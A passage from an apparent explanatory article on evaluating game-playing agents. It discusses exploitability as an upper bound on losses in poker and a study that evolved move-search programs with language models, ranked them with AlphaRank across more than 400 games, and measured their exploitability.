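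Rudolph and colleagues add that agents with low but positive exploitability also tend to win reliably in complex games, and head-to-head results in their experiments largely matched the exploitability results. PULPO's success shows that there are exceptions, especially when an agent is designed to profit from weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues also doubt that an opponent could win the full 135 milliblinds per game from Hyperborean without knowing its complete strategy. Exploitability is therefore an upper limit on an agent's losses, but it can be a poor predictor of its actual losses.

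For the other goals, researchers can report winnings against named opponents, results with unfamiliar partners, and the players' total payoff in games where cooperation matters. For example, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used language models to evolve programs that search for good moves and tested them on more than 400 games, many of them not two-player zero-sum. They ranked the programs within each game using AlphaRank, a method that can handle circular results. They then treated each game's ranking as a ballot and combined the ballots into overall ratings, so that games with large payoffs wouldn't dominate.

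They also calculated exact exploitability, again as the average gain, on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. This was an independent test because evolution had selected programs for their payoffs against particular opponents, not for low exploitability. Adding a component that guesses an opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice, because an opponent that knows how the program guesses can mislead it through its actions.
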